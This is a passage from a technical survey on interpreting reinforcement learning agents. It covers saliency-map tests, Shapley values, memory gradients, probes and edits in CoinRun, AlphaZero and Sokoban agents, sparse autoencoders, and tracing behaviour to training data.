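Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Most did, but maps made by Greydanus's method changed little when the output layer became random, even though this layer directly determines the action. This happened because the method adds up changes over all actions. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

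For the second test, they hid the whole frame and uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured the value estimate for the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the action's advantage. They hid pixels with either black or random noise. The table shows some results for Ms. Pac-Man, including a baseline that ranks the pixels at random.

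| Output measured and type of cover | Black squares | Greydanus | SARFA | RISE | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

The black-square method covers one square of the frame at a time, and RISE covers many random areas at once. When the test covered parts of the frame with black, the black-square method was best at finding what affects the value, and SARFA was best at finding what affects the advantage. When the test used noise instead, both did worse than a random ranking. When Huber and colleagues switched the squares from black to grey, the method's value score under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its scores under black fell to about the level of a random ranking.

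No method did well on every measure, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned the settings on the same kind of test. A map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change, which may differ from its sensitivity to the object's absence. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the advice to first determine which type of perturbation suits the task.

Researchers who work with classifiers have the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one. An agent has no true class, but the engineer has a similar choice between measuring value and measuring advantage.

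### Shapley values: action, prediction and return

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map of the policy shows only what affects the action, not whether the agent would do worse without that information. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. Both routes are equally short, so the sign strongly affects the action but not the return.

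Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the features of the state, and v(C) is the quantity to be explained when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers all sets that do not contain i. This is the average change in v when feature i becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known. It is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that a feature that never changes v gets zero.

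The result depends on the choice of v. Beechey and colleagues give an example with four squares in two rows, where the best move is always north. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Suppose v is the predicted value and the agent is in a lower square. With neither coordinate known, the average prediction is 8.5, and learning the row lowers it to 8. The change is the same if the column is already known, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5.

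But the agent goes north whether or not it knows the row, so its actual return is 8 in every case. To capture this, Beechey and colleagues define v(C) as the expected return when the agent acts on only the features in C in this state and acts normally in all other states. When features are missing, the agent averages its action probabilities over all the states that match the known features, weighted by how often it visits each one. Under this definition, the row contributes nothing to the return.

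The opposite mistake occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted value is the same in every position and all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero. Even the two squares whose marks show that it must block get zero, although they affect the actual return.

Information can also have a negative value. In a game where a taxi must collect a passenger, knowing the destination without knowing the passenger's location makes the agent more likely to drive to the destination first, which lowers its return.

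*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), a longer version, calls the three targets behaviour, predictions and outcomes. It argues that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents often confused these targets and never explained outcomes.

The number of feature sets to evaluate doubles with each added feature. A Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536 sets, and an 80 × 80 frame has 6,400 pixels. Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features and sampling sets, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations for the same three targets. When outcomes are random, each estimate of the return also needs many rollouts.

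These Shapley values also depend on where the agent goes. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, one coordinate is enough to identify the right action only because a trained agent never visits a certain square. Earlier in training, when the agent still went there, the same coordinate would have had a different Shapley value.

### Comparing maps during training

Researchers also use saliency maps to track how an agent changes as it learns. Most earlier work used the maps as an exploratory tool, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to make this tracking systematic. It describes a 2021 study of PPO agents on Atari games, in which the agents' saliency maps grew more similar to where human players look as the agents improved.

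As with counts of dormant units, a fair comparison of an agent's versions uses the same reference frames for all of them. Greydanus and colleagues did this with frames from the games of fully trained agents, but an early version would rarely have reached those scenes.

### When the cue is no longer visible

Suppose a lamp at the start of the maze is green if the exit is on the left and red if it is on the right. The robot drives ten steps down a plain corridor to a junction that looks the same in both cases. An agent that sees only the last four frames has to guess which way to turn, but a recurrent agent can learn to turn correctly every time.

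A saliency map of the frame at the junction cannot show the lamp, because the lamp is not in the frame. The map may be bright on the opening in the wall, which the robot uses to decide when to turn. The robot turns right at an identical opening after a red lamp, so the choice between left and right must come from its memory. An engineer looking only at the map might wrongly conclude that something about the opening makes the robot turn left.

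This problem affects one of Greydanus and colleagues' conclusions. Their Pong agent's map was dark on the approaching ball, which they took as evidence that the agent was exploiting its opponent's predictable movements. But their agents were recurrent and the method blurred only the current frame, so the agent could have been using the ball's position and speed from earlier frames.

They also ran a preliminary test of memory by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. The test indicates when memory matters but not what it contains. They acknowledged that the policy may simply be sensitive to any change at that moment.

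To trace an action back to the lamp, the engineer can differentiate through the memory. If h_t is the memory after step t, the effect of an early observation o_t on the output y_n at step n is

∂y_n/∂o_t = (∂y_n/∂h_n) (∂h_n/∂h_{n−1}) … (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) (∂h_t/∂o_t)

This produces one saliency map for every past frame. But the derivative can be close to zero even for a cue that determines the action. Suppose the robot stores the lamp's colour in a single memory unit as tanh(5x), where x is +1 for green and −1 for red. Switching the lamp from red to green changes the unit's output from almost −1 to almost +1. The derivative at either colour is only about 0.0009, because a slightly paler green is still stored as green. A gradient map could therefore be dark on the lamp even though the robot's choice depends entirely on it.

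In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used such gradients to measure how agents use memory. They built pairs of games that differ only in whether the screen shows everything the agent needs. For each past frame, they divided the size of its gradient by the total over the episode, then averaged the results over many episodes.

Wang and colleagues found that early frames influence an agent even when the current screen shows everything. They had expected nearly all of the influence to come from the last third of the episode, but it was spread over the whole episode for all seven kinds of memory they tested. They call this smearing credit over irrelevant history. It need not lower the return, but they also showed that unfamiliar observations can contaminate the memory and disturb the policy long afterwards. A bright early frame in a saliency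 map may therefore show a real influence on the agent that is irrelevant to solving the task.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce these gradients to one number, the average distance the agent looks back:

ρ = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

Here T is the last step, and w_t is the size of the gradient with respect to the observation at step t. On a test task with a known answer, in which the agent must repeat what it saw k steps ago, the measured range grew with k.

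The number itself is harder to interpret. If w_t counts only the final output, a perfect k-step copier scores exactly k. In the paper's experiments, w_t is an average over the outputs at all later steps, so a perfect five-step copier scores about 10 over 20 steps. The paper also gives different figures for the same architecture on CartPole, about 3 in one passage and about 10 in another. Averaging can also hide the cue. If half the weight is on the lamp ten steps back and half is on a frame two steps back, the range is 6, but the frame six steps back shows only plain corridor.

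Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by rebuilding the agent's memory at every step from only the last m observations and measuring the return for m from 1 to 64. On partially observable tasks, the return recovered only once m exceeded the measured range. For the maze robot, the return should jump when m becomes large enough for the last m observations to include the lamp.

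Cutting the history can also lower the performance of an agent that doesn't need it. On ordinary CartPole, where the current observation is almost sufficient, agents did worse when given only that observation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is because the agents had trained with a full history, so such a short one was unlike their training data.

For the maze, the engineer can avoid this problem by changing only the lamp's colour. She takes a recorded episode with a green lamp, replaces the first frame with one that shows a red lamp, and runs the rest of the recording through the network unchanged. The robot has seen both colours in training, and the corridor looks the same after either colour. If the robot's preferred turn at the junction switches from left to right, the lamp determined the choice.

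## Feature visualisation, probes and edits to the network

Swapping the lamp's colour in a recording shows whether the maze robot's turn at the junction depends on that colour. If it does, the robot's memory must hold the colour for the ten steps between the lamp and the junction, and an engineer has to look inside the network to find where it is stored.

A researcher can ask which inputs activate a memory unit in a robot's network, what she can read from the unit's activity, and whether the robot uses that activity. Suppose two units are on after a green lamp and off after a red one, but only unit A connects to the policy's output. She can read the lamp's colour from either unit with perfect accuracy, but only switching off unit A can change the robot's turn.

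She can use recordings of observations and activations alone to find out what excites a unit and what she can decode from it. But she can't tell from them which unit the robot uses, because A and B agree in every recording. To find that out, she has to change one unit, leave the other alone, and check whether the action changes.

### What excites a unit in CoinRun

Feature visualisation produces images that show what a unit responds to. The usual method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. It works well for classifiers trained on large collections of photographs.

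In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried it on an agent for CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps. It has no memory and sees one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time, with its speed shown in a corner. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level.

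Beyond the first layer, the method produced only featureless clouds of colour. Stronger random shifts of the image, penalties on extreme colours, noisy training images and randomly drawn game characters all failed to help. Hilton and colleagues think the agent recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images in the game but gives unpredictable results on the unnatural images that the method creates.

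They had more success with real frames. They passed a few thousand observations through the network, grouped units that tended to activate together, and displayed the image patches that activated each group most strongly. Some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or platform edges. The patches can still mislead. For example, one group responded both to coins and to the painted speed marker when the agent was moving right at full speed. With any agent, the patches also show only places it has visited.

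To find the groups that matter for the value estimate, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients. If a is the vector of activations in a hidden layer and F(a) is the resulting value estimate, the contributions of the activations are

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so the method divides the estimate among the units. This helped explain errors. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

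The sign of a contribution is less reliable. Suppose coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same either way, but someone inspecting the second network might think it treats walls as a danger.

### Removing a feature from the network

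Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network's weights. If v is the direction in activation space that stands for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that direction from any activation vector and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer, so the later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. They made a second agent blind to enemies moving left in the same way, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

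| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly caused the failures expected from its label, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these directions to avoid the objects. If a label were wrong, the edit would have caused other failures or none. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in collisions with enemies moving right.

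The edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws, however. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.2% of levels. The edit caused only about 39% as many failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When an edit has little effect, the agent may still use the information but have another way of detecting it.

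Finding a coin detector also doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, since the coin is always at the end. The section on changing the environment covers this problem.

### Do interpretable features need varied training levels?

Hilton and colleagues found object detectors mainly in one layer. CoinRun rearranges its objects from level to level but keeps its colours and rules the same. This led them to the diversity hypothesis that a network usually develops interpretable features for one kind of thing, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise them, so it does not need a general detector.

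To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per agent was interpretable. The table shows the share judged interpretable, averaged over agents and judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
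| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so an engineer looking only at training returns would see no difference between them. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges weren't told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it from the value curves, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also found that more varied graphics didn't make feature visualisation work, which suggests that variety may matter only where the task requires the agent to deal with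 it.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the lamp was green, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses w and b to match known labels. The network itself stays frozen. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on episodes it did not train on.

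A probe may be accurate only because it computes the answer itself from a copy of the input that the network passes along. No layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself, so a probe measures how easily a simple model can extract that information. For this reason, researchers keep probes small and compare them with a baseline probe that receives the raw input. They also use control tasks, which replace the labels with arbitrary ones. If a probe fits those well too, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

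McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used both comparisons in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself. Its network estimates the expected result and proposes moves for a search program to examine. The researchers took positions from human games and computed the value of many human concepts in each, from whether the player has two bishops to the overall score given by the program Stockfish. They then trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved version of the network, usually on about 100,000 positions, with a penalty that kept most of the probe's weights at zero.

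Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the board. After 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's score. Checkmate threats by the opponent became steadily easier to read in later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other quantities, such as the difference in material, were easiest to read in an early layer and then became harder to read, so an engineer who probed only the last layer would have missed them.

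McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's predicted score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 of those where the probe's score was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score can leave out a capture in progress because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

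A low probe score doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. A network might signal that a queen is under attack at whichever square the queen occupies, and a probe limited to a few squares would then miss many cases. A high score may come from a different concept that usually occurs with the intended one. McGrath and colleagues make no causal claims and explain why the concepts would be hard to test causally. For example, if a queen shields its king from check, removing the queen to change one concept also puts the king in check.

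Probing carries over to AlphaZero almost unchanged from supervised learning, because the full state of the game is visible and each concept's value can be computed. But probing can only find concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for new concepts, using its training history to select complex positions. They kept the concepts they could teach to another network and turned them into puzzles, which four top grandmasters studied.

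### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which plays well without any built-in planning program. Its memory is a grid with a set of numbers for every square of the board, and the agent updates it three times before each action.

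In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the agent's memory contains a plan. For every square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The labels came from what the agent did later in the same episode.

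A probe that read only the 32 numbers stored at one square did far better than a baseline that received the board. The probe had 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle by itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to its input barely helped, so the agent appears to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

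Decoding the plan in an agent's memory can also explain behaviour that looks like a fault. DRC agents sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces their reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the decoded plans were worse than usual when the circling began and improved about 60% faster per step while it lasted. Making the agent wait six steps before it moved eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning, so an engineer who penalised the circling might make it play worse.

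### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these plans by editing its memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

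| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Without the comparison to random vectors, the edits would look more specific than they are. Almost any large disturbance may push the agent off its usual route, and these levels had only one obvious alternative. The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five sets. Each figure covers 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The clearest evidence of a specific effect comes from edits to the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

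Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

If the output is 2 and α is 10, the edit raises the output to 10, and if the output is already above 10, the edit does nothing. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction score, F1, is high only if a probe finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, leaving out directions that would obviously trap a box.

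| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box well, but edits based on it almost never worked. From the prediction scores alone, someone could easily have concluded that the agent chooses its moves by first selecting a box.

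An agent may use information even if editing it has only a weak effect. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan and may have contradicted the edit. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, on easy puzzles, and their edits to the agent's direction worked in over 90% of levels. The success rate therefore depends on the edit and the level as well as on what information the agent uses.

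In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found another reason for the weak effect. They examined each of the 96 channels in the agent's memory, where a channel holds one number per square. They could describe the function of 75 channels, and 59 stored parts of planned paths. A channel for "right", for example, is active on squares from which a box or the agent will later move right. Researchers can read the plan from such a channel without a probe.

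Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe. According to the 2025 study, the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53.2% figure understates the effect, because the test included steps when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it is not. For the boxes, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and using the probe worked in 82.5%. Edits to channels that hold the next action worked almost every time, but this is weaker evidence of planning because those channels directly determine the output.

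The team also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

These edits helped resolve whether the agent compares several plans, a question that probes had left open. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that it does, and their probe for the value of a plan had failed. They reported this with low confidence. In the 2025 study, two equally good paths could be active at once until the stronger one suppressed the other. When the team cut the connections between the two channels involved, both paths stayed active.

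The 2025 study examined one agent in detail and found the same mechanisms in four others trained with different seeds. The agent had trained on 900,000 levels, so its interpretable channels fit the diversity hypothesis. The study did not test that hypothesis, because it had no comparison agent trained on only a few levels.

### Reading beliefs from memory

A Sokoban agent's observation shows the whole board, so a probe that receives the current observation is a fair baseline. A robot with a camera may have stored information from earlier frames. A probe on its memory would beat that baseline even if the memory only stored old images, so the baseline should receive the earlier frames too.

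Under partial observability, the best an agent can do is to track its belief, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done:

b(s) = p(s | history)

After an action a and a new observation o′, the belief changes to

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a green lamp means left, and the robot's camera misreads the lamp's colour 20% of the time. After one green reading, the belief in "left" is 0.8. After a second, independent green reading, it rises to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.94.

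In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information agents' memories contain about such beliefs. One of their tasks, T-Maze, resembles the maze with the lamp. The first observation shows the direction of the treasure, which the agent has to remember along a corridor of 50 or 100 squares. They trained recurrent versions of DQN with five kinds of memory. They then trained a separate network to estimate the mutual information between memory and belief, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits.

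As agents learned, the mutual information between memory and belief rose along with the return. In the 50-square maze, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82, and no agent with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. In the other tasks, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. When Lambrechts and colleagues added random variables irrelevant to the task, the information about them in the agents' memory declined during training.

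A high total doesn't show that the memory holds the treasure's location. The 50-square maze has 102 possible states, 51 positions for each of the two treasure locations. An agent that tracks its position perfectly but has forgotten the treasure's location would have log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits, which is above the 5-bit threshold, yet it would still have to guess at the end of the corridor. A separate probe for the treasure's location would reveal this. The study also didn't edit the memory, so it shows only a correlation between information and return.

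Computing the belief exactly requires the environment's probabilities T and O, which Lambrechts and colleagues knew because they had chosen simple simulated tasks. In a larger simulator, an engineer can instead train a probe to predict the hidden state, such as which side the exit is on. If she trains it to output accurate probabilities, they approximate the belief as far as the memory preserves it. The simulator supplies the labels for this training, so with a physical robot someone would have to measure the hidden state separately.

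The probe's maximum accuracy is also below 100%. If the robot gets one reading of the lamp, even with perfect memory it can predict the exit's side correctly only 80% of the time. Engineers should therefore compare the probe with the best possible prediction from the history, which a belief calculation or a separate network trained on full histories can estimate. An engineer used to supervised learning might instead compare it with 100% and wrongly take the missing 20% as a sign that the robot forgets.

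### Whether a probe outlasts a checkpoint

A probe fitted to one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) may fail at the next, even if the agent behaves identically. Suppose unit A stores the lamp's colour and unit B stores the robot's speed. If training swaps the two units, along with all their connections, the network computes the same actions as before, but the old probe's input from unit A is now the speed. Training rarely produces such a clean swap, but Lambrechts and colleagues found that the information in memory kept changing long after agents had reached the best policy, which suggests that the memory itself was still changing.

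The engineer can check by running both networks on the same recorded sequences and fitting a new probe to the later network. If the old probe still works, the later network still stores the colour in a form that probe can read. If only the new probe works, the network has changed how it stores the colour. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer read the colour, although the network may still store it in a more complicated form. An edit based on an old probe needs the same check, because adding the probe's vector to a later network's activations may change the speed instead of the colour.

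McGrath and colleagues fitted new probes at every checkpoint using the same set of human games, so changes in accuracy had to come from the network. Probe accuracy for many concepts rose at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

Keeping the data fixed is harder when the labels describe the agent's own future. Bush and colleagues measured their Sokoban probes every million steps for the first 50 million of training. Probe scores rose as the agent became better able to benefit from extra thinking time. However, an untrained agent moves erratically, so its future moves are hard to predict from any information. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more predictable behaviour, and fitting the raw-observation baseline at each checkpoint would show how much.

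The same problem affects mutual information. An agent that never leaves the start of the corridor has few different beliefs, so its memory can't contain many bits about them. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore also measured mutual information on histories from a completely random policy, whose behaviour doesn't change during training. The mutual information still rose, so the memory had improved.

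### Sparse autoencoders on game and robot agents

Probes require the engineer to choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into features without labels. It is a small network that converts an activation vector x into a longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from it:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here σ is typically a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

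‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

so the features have to reproduce the activations while as few as possible are active. This can separate quantities that share units. Suppose a network represents a red door, a lamp and a junction in just two units, as the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit has a simple meaning, but an autoencoder with three features can assign one to each direction. It works best if the three objects rarely appear together.

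Researchers are now applying sparse autoencoders to agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses a game-playing agent and adds a loss term that rewards features for predicting the agent's action scores. The term helps the features retain information relevant to behaviour, but it also makes their ability to predict actions weaker evidence that the agent uses them, so showing that it does requires editing the features.

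*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a vision-language-action policy, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for signs of success and failure in such policies. Its autoencoder has 2,048 features, keeps only the 64 most active at each step, and is trained on 500 rollouts.

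If an engineer tested each of 2,048 features for a link with failure at the usual 5% level, about 100 would pass by luck even if none were related to failure. The thousands of steps in the recordings don't solve this, because all steps of a rollout share one outcome. She should confirm promising features on new rollouts before testing them with edits.

Features can also go out of date as the agent learns. *SAEPO* (2026), a training method that uses sparse features to assign credit to individual tokens, fits its autoencoder before reinforcement learning begins and then freezes it. This assumes that the features remain valid while the policy changes. An engineer can partly check this by tracking the reconstruction error on current activations. If the error rises, the old features no longer describe the network well. A steady error is less conclusive because a feature can still help reconstruct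 the activations after it has started responding to something else, so the engineer should also recheck which observations activate it.

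## Tracing behaviour back to training experience

Switching off a memory unit can show that the maze robot turns left because that unit stores information about a green lamp, but it doesn't show how the robot learned to do this. Data attribution estimates how much a particular training record changed the trained model. If the robot keeps taking a wrong turn at red doors, an engineer could use data attribution to look for the recorded steps from which it learned the habit.

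A developer can check whether a photograph influenced an image classifier's behaviour by retraining without it, since all the other photographs stay the same. If she retrains a reinforcement learning robot without one step, it may act differently from then on and record different steps. Retraining without a step can therefore mean either keeping the other recorded steps fixed or letting the robot collect new ones.

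### Influence functions and TracIn on a fixed dataset

Training a large network again for every record would take too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning models in 2017, estimate the result from derivatives instead. Removing a record z from the dataset changes a quantity f by about

(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

θ stands for the trained weights, n for the number of records and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on record z. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. The quantity f could be the loss on a test photograph.

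Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input, and training minimises ½(θ − y)² over ten labels y that average 0.6. The best θ is 0.6, and H is 1. For a record with the label 0.9, the gradient is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the formula predicts that removing the record will change θ by −0.03. The remaining nine labels average 0.567, so the true change is −0.033.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption does not hold for agents because their training data keep changing.

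TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, follows the training steps instead. An update with learning rate η moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss, so the record's share of the resulting fall in f is about η ∇f · ∇ℓ. TracIn adds up these shares:

TracIn(z) = Σ_j η_j ∇f(θ_j) · ∇ℓ(θ_j, z)

where the sum covers every update j whose batch contained z. If f is a test loss, a positive score means that the record lowered it. For example, suppose the gradient of the test loss is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1. A record with the gradient (3, −1) lowers the test loss by about 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, and one with the gradient (−2, −1) raises it by about 0.4.

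TracIn doesn't require training to reach a minimum, but it measures only the direct effect of each update, so it can miss the most important record. Suppose the robot keeps its value estimates in a table with one entry per square, and f is the estimate for the junction. The step into the exit changes only the entry for the last square. Later updates carry the value back, square by square, to the junction. The junction's estimate would have stayed at zero without the exit step, but that step gets a TracIn score of zero because its update didn't change the junction's entry.

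### Replay and re-collection

The replay counterfactual is what the agent would have learned without a given training record if all later data had stayed the same. In the re-collection counterfactual, the agent trained without that record gathers its own later data and learns from it.

The difference appears even with two slot machine arms and two pulls. Arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B always pays 1. The agent's estimates start at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and each reward replaces the estimate for the arm pulled. The agent first pulls B to explore, then pulls whichever arm has the higher estimate. The table shows what happens if the agent makes the first pull but doesn't learn from it.

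| | Actual training | Replay without the first update | Re-collection without the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates after the first pull | A 0.5, B 1 | A 0.5, B 0.4 | A 0.5, B 0.4 |
| Second record | B pays 1 | B pays 1, as in the log | A pays 0.5 |
| Final estimates | A 0.5, B 1 | A 0.5, B 1 | A 0.5, B 0.4 |
| Reward per pull from then on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under replay, the first update has zero influence, because the agent learns the same thing from the second record. Under re-collection, the second record would not exist. The agent would have pulled A and kept pulling it, losing 0.5 each time.

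Both answers are correct. An engineer needs the replay answer to clean a log before training on it again, and the re-collection answer to find out how the agent discovered arm B.

The loss under re-collection may also be temporary. If the agent picks a random arm on 10% of later pulls, it tries B on 5% of them. The chance that it still hasn't tried B is 60% after 10 more pulls and 5% after 60.

To measure the re-collection effect directly, the engineer can load a checkpoint from just before the update, skip the update, continue training, and compare the result with ordinary training from the same checkpoint. Chance also affects the outcome, so she needs to repeat both runs many times, which is rarely practical on a physical robot.

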